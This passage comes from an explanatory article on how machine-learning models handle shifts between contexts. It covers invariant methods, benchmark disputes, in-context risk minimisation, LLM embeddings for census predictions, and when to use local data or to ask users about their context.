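But the difference I(φ(X);C|Y) − I(φ(X);C) always equals I(Y;C|φ(X)) − I(Y;C). The first inequality requires this difference to be at least zero and the second requires it to be at most zero, so both can hold only if it is zero.

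In the two towns it is not zero. Advertising alone gives a clue to a shop's town, but it adds almost nothing once sales are known, because sales almost always identify the town. The first inequality therefore fails. The theorem covers only a special case, and the simulations are better support for the advice to learn context-specific relationships.

The evidence from real data is mixed. On tabular benchmarks without careful tuning, XGBoost averaged 77.0% accuracy in new contexts and IRM 64.9%. After tuning on five datasets, an ordinary neural network reached 80.9% and IRM 65.5%. Some of IRM's deficit comes from failed training. On the diabetes data, its accuracy averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 32 points between runs.

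Reddy and colleagues also estimated how much the relationship changes between contexts in these datasets, and took the result as a sign of hidden variables. The estimate was about 2 for most of the datasets, but knowing the context can remove at most one bit of uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome, so these estimates cannot be right. Hidden variables are a plausible explanation for what Nastl and Hardt found, but this measurement does not establish that they are the cause.

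### Do the benchmarks contain harmful patterns?

Defenders of causal and invariant methods reply that the tests were unsuitable. Machlanski and colleagues looked at the three tasks where using all inputs had the largest advantage (income, public health insurance and voting). In the original paper's plots, many of the inputs labelled causal, such as place of birth and race for income, had the least stable relationships with the outcome. Many of the other inputs hardly changed, so including them improved the model.

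Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or the data lacked important variables, so the theory's conditions did not hold. Nastl and Hardt agree that their results don't contradict the theory, and argue that its conditions seldom hold in this kind of data. Under either view, a developer can't rely on an input being called a cause, and somebody has to check whether its effect is stable.

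Another objection is that the new contexts in popular benchmarks don't disrupt local patterns enough. Salaudeen and colleagues, in their paper on benchmark design, attribute the success of ordinary training to datasets in which no local pattern changes in a harmful way. *Spawrious* (2023) criticizes DomainBed, a widely used collection of image tests, on similar grounds. In one satellite dataset, for instance, the test pictures come from later years but do not reverse a pattern that held in the training pictures.

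The objection has merit, but most of the methods still did poorly in tests with harmful patterns. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial patterns to medical data and reversed them in the target data. Methods designed to work in new contexts beat ordinary training significantly only when the pattern was extremely strong. Even then, they did much worse than an ordinary model trained on data without the added pattern. So discarding the pattern would have helped a great deal, but the methods largely failed to discard it.

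Better data may help a model more than a better method, and one context that contradicts a local pattern is more useful than several that repeat it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports adding another context to Colored MNIST. When colour mostly indicated the correct label in that context, accuracy in the worst context was far below typical accuracy. When colour mostly indicated the wrong label, the gap was much smaller.

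In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen warns against assuming that ordinary training on very large datasets is always enough. The disagreement is now mostly about how often a new context reverses a pattern rather than slightly weakening it. The benchmarks suggest that a reversal strong enough to lower overall accuracy is uncommon. But Salaudeen and colleagues found large groups of X-rays on which models with better overall results did worse, so a good average does not rule out such a reversal.

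### Unlabelled examples as context

If the context is worth knowing, the inputs themselves may reveal it, as average advertising did. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, train a model to use such clues without anyone choosing them in advance. Their method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), borrows from language models, which use the earlier words in a text to interpret the next one:

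1. Pick a training context at random and draw a sequence of cases from it.
2. Have the model predict the outcome of each case from its own inputs and the inputs of the cases before it, without their outcomes.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its errors, then repeat with other contexts.
4. In the target, let the model see the inputs of earlier cases as they arrive.

Suppose the gift shop's shelf is 80% red before the festival and 20% red otherwise, and both kinds of shelf are equally common in the training data. A red box has a 0.6 chance of selling before the festival and a 0.3 chance otherwise. If the model sees only one red box, there is an 80% chance that the box came from a festival shelf, so the best estimate of its chance of selling is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. If the last three boxes from the same shelf were plain, a festival shelf is very unlikely and the best estimate falls to 0.32.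 If all three were red, it rises to 0.60.

Gupta and colleagues prove that the ideal version of their method is identical to ordinary pooled training when it has no earlier cases from a context. As the number of earlier cases grows, it approaches a model trained for that context, provided the inputs reveal everything about the context that matters for the prediction. The guarantee for new contexts is narrower, applying only to a simplified kind of data and to contexts similar enough to one seen in training.

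They report significant improvements on several benchmarks. But the method cannot help when contexts look alike and only outcomes differ. If the shelf is half red in both January and June, the model cannot detect the festival from a thousand earlier boxes, and the estimate stays at 0.45.

### Describing a state to a model

A developer who knows where the target is can also describe it in words. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, using census records from the 50 American states and Washington, D.C. They predicted income, changes of address and public health insurance coverage. Each of the 51 places served as a source for the other 50, which gave 7,650 source-target pairs across the three outcomes.

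They wrote each record as sentences, such as "The age is 40", and had a language model convert the text into 4,096 numbers. A small neural network then made the prediction from these numbers. They hoped the language model had learned enough about jobs, schools and households to make up for missing variables.

Zeng and colleagues compared the methods only on moves where the best one beat the runner-up by more than one point of macro F1, a score that gives both answers equal weight however common each is. The table shows how often the network using the language model's numbers came first in those moves.

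| Outcome | Trained on the source only | Adjusted with 32 labelled target records |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Change of address | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

The scores in the middle column are slightly inflated, because the researchers used 32 other labelled records from the target to choose each model's settings. Adjusting the models with 32 records still helped, especially where the relationship had changed most. For health insurance, it raised the score by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 moves and 5.4 points over the 500 with the largest change.

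For health insurance and changes of address, using 32 labeled records for adjustment and 32 for choosing the settings worked better than using all 64 for the settings, so the result was not just due to having more labels for choosing the settings. For income, the difference was marginal.

Zeng and colleagues then added a description of each state, either from Wikipedia's account of its economy or from GPT-4. Without adjustment, the descriptions improved predictions of income but worsened predictions of address changes. With adjustment, they improved predictions of health insurance, where Wikipedia's text added 1.4 points on average, but again worsened predictions of address changes.

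The design of the experiment may explain these uneven results. Each model trained on one source state, so every training record had the same description, and the network could not learn how outcomes vary with a state's economy. Training one model on forty states, each with its own description, would be a fairer test. The model in the advertising example also needed two towns to learn what the average meant.

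### Dates and countries as inputs

A date column helps a model with recurring patterns, such as a festival, once the data cover at least one full cycle. It helps less with patterns that move in one direction. A decision tree treats all dates after the end of its training data alike, so it applies the latest rule it learned to every later year. To predict further changes, a model has to learn how relationships tend to change, for example by training on many simulated histories in which they drift. It would then extend a trend into the future and be wrong whenever the trend stopped.

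For an image model such as CLIP, a developer can add the country or a visual detail to the captions, so that "a stove" becomes "a stove in Burundi" or "a stove with one burner". This requires no retraining, but it can only use what the model has already learned about stoves in Burundi. If the training captions rarely mentioned the country, its name may add little or introduce a stereotype. Naming a country considerably improved language models' advice about customs but still left many answers incomplete, so a developer should test such captions on local pictures before relying on them.

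### Local labels, a local model or one model for all

If a developer can get labelled records from the target, even a few may be better than a high-confidence rule from elsewhere. Suppose a source model gives a red box a 60% chance of selling, but the true figure in the new town is 30%. An estimate from n local boxes has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7/n, compared with 0.3² = 0.09 for the source model, so three local boxes are enough to do better on average. If the source model were wrong by only 5 points, it would take more than 84. A developer therefore needs more local data to justify ignoring the source model when the two places are similar.

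A real model estimates many such rates at once, so training one from scratch takes far more records. Adjusting a source model, as Zeng and colleagues did, is therefore often the best first step. But testing the adjusted model properly still takes several hundred more labelled records.

An institution with plenty of records can train its own model. As Nigam Shah points out, a hospital's model need not work at every hospital. Removing local patterns would make it worse for the patients it serves. Hospitals can still share a training procedure and each run it on their own records, as in the earlier study of children's intensive care.

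A hospital with its own model needs enough patients to train it, staff who can test it and a plan for retraining it when treatment changes. A small clinic may have none of these. It is better served by a shared model trained on data from many clinics, if each record is labelled with its clinic and the model can learn a different effect for each clinic.

Discarding a pattern makes most sense when the target setting is unknown, no labels will arrive in time, and a reversal of the pattern would do serious harm. The cough models that used the sound of a phone to predict tuberculosis are a good example.

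### When the context is unknown at use

Sometimes a model's input doesn't show where or when it was collected. The model then needs an average over the possible contexts, weighted by how common each will be in use, which may differ from how common it was in training. In the pooled ledger, 90% of red boxes came from festival weeks, so the model learned an estimate of 57%. If only 10% of red boxes in use come from festival weeks, the right average is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 33%. A developer with a rough idea of where people will use the model can make this correction without new labels.

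If the proportions are unknown, an estimate of 45% is off by at most 15 points. That error may still be too large for someone ordering a year's stock. Asking about the context is more useful when the answers for the two cases are further apart, and it isn't worth doing if the model would recommend the same order in both.

When the answers differ, the simplest remedy is to ask which context applies. A form can include a field for the hospital or country, and a chatbot can ask where the party is before advising a guest about opening a present. If asking is impractical, the chatbot can give both answers with their conditions, such as putting the present aside in Indonesia and opening it at once in Australia. A predictive model can show its estimate for each plausible context, or pass the case to a person when those estimates lead to different decisions.
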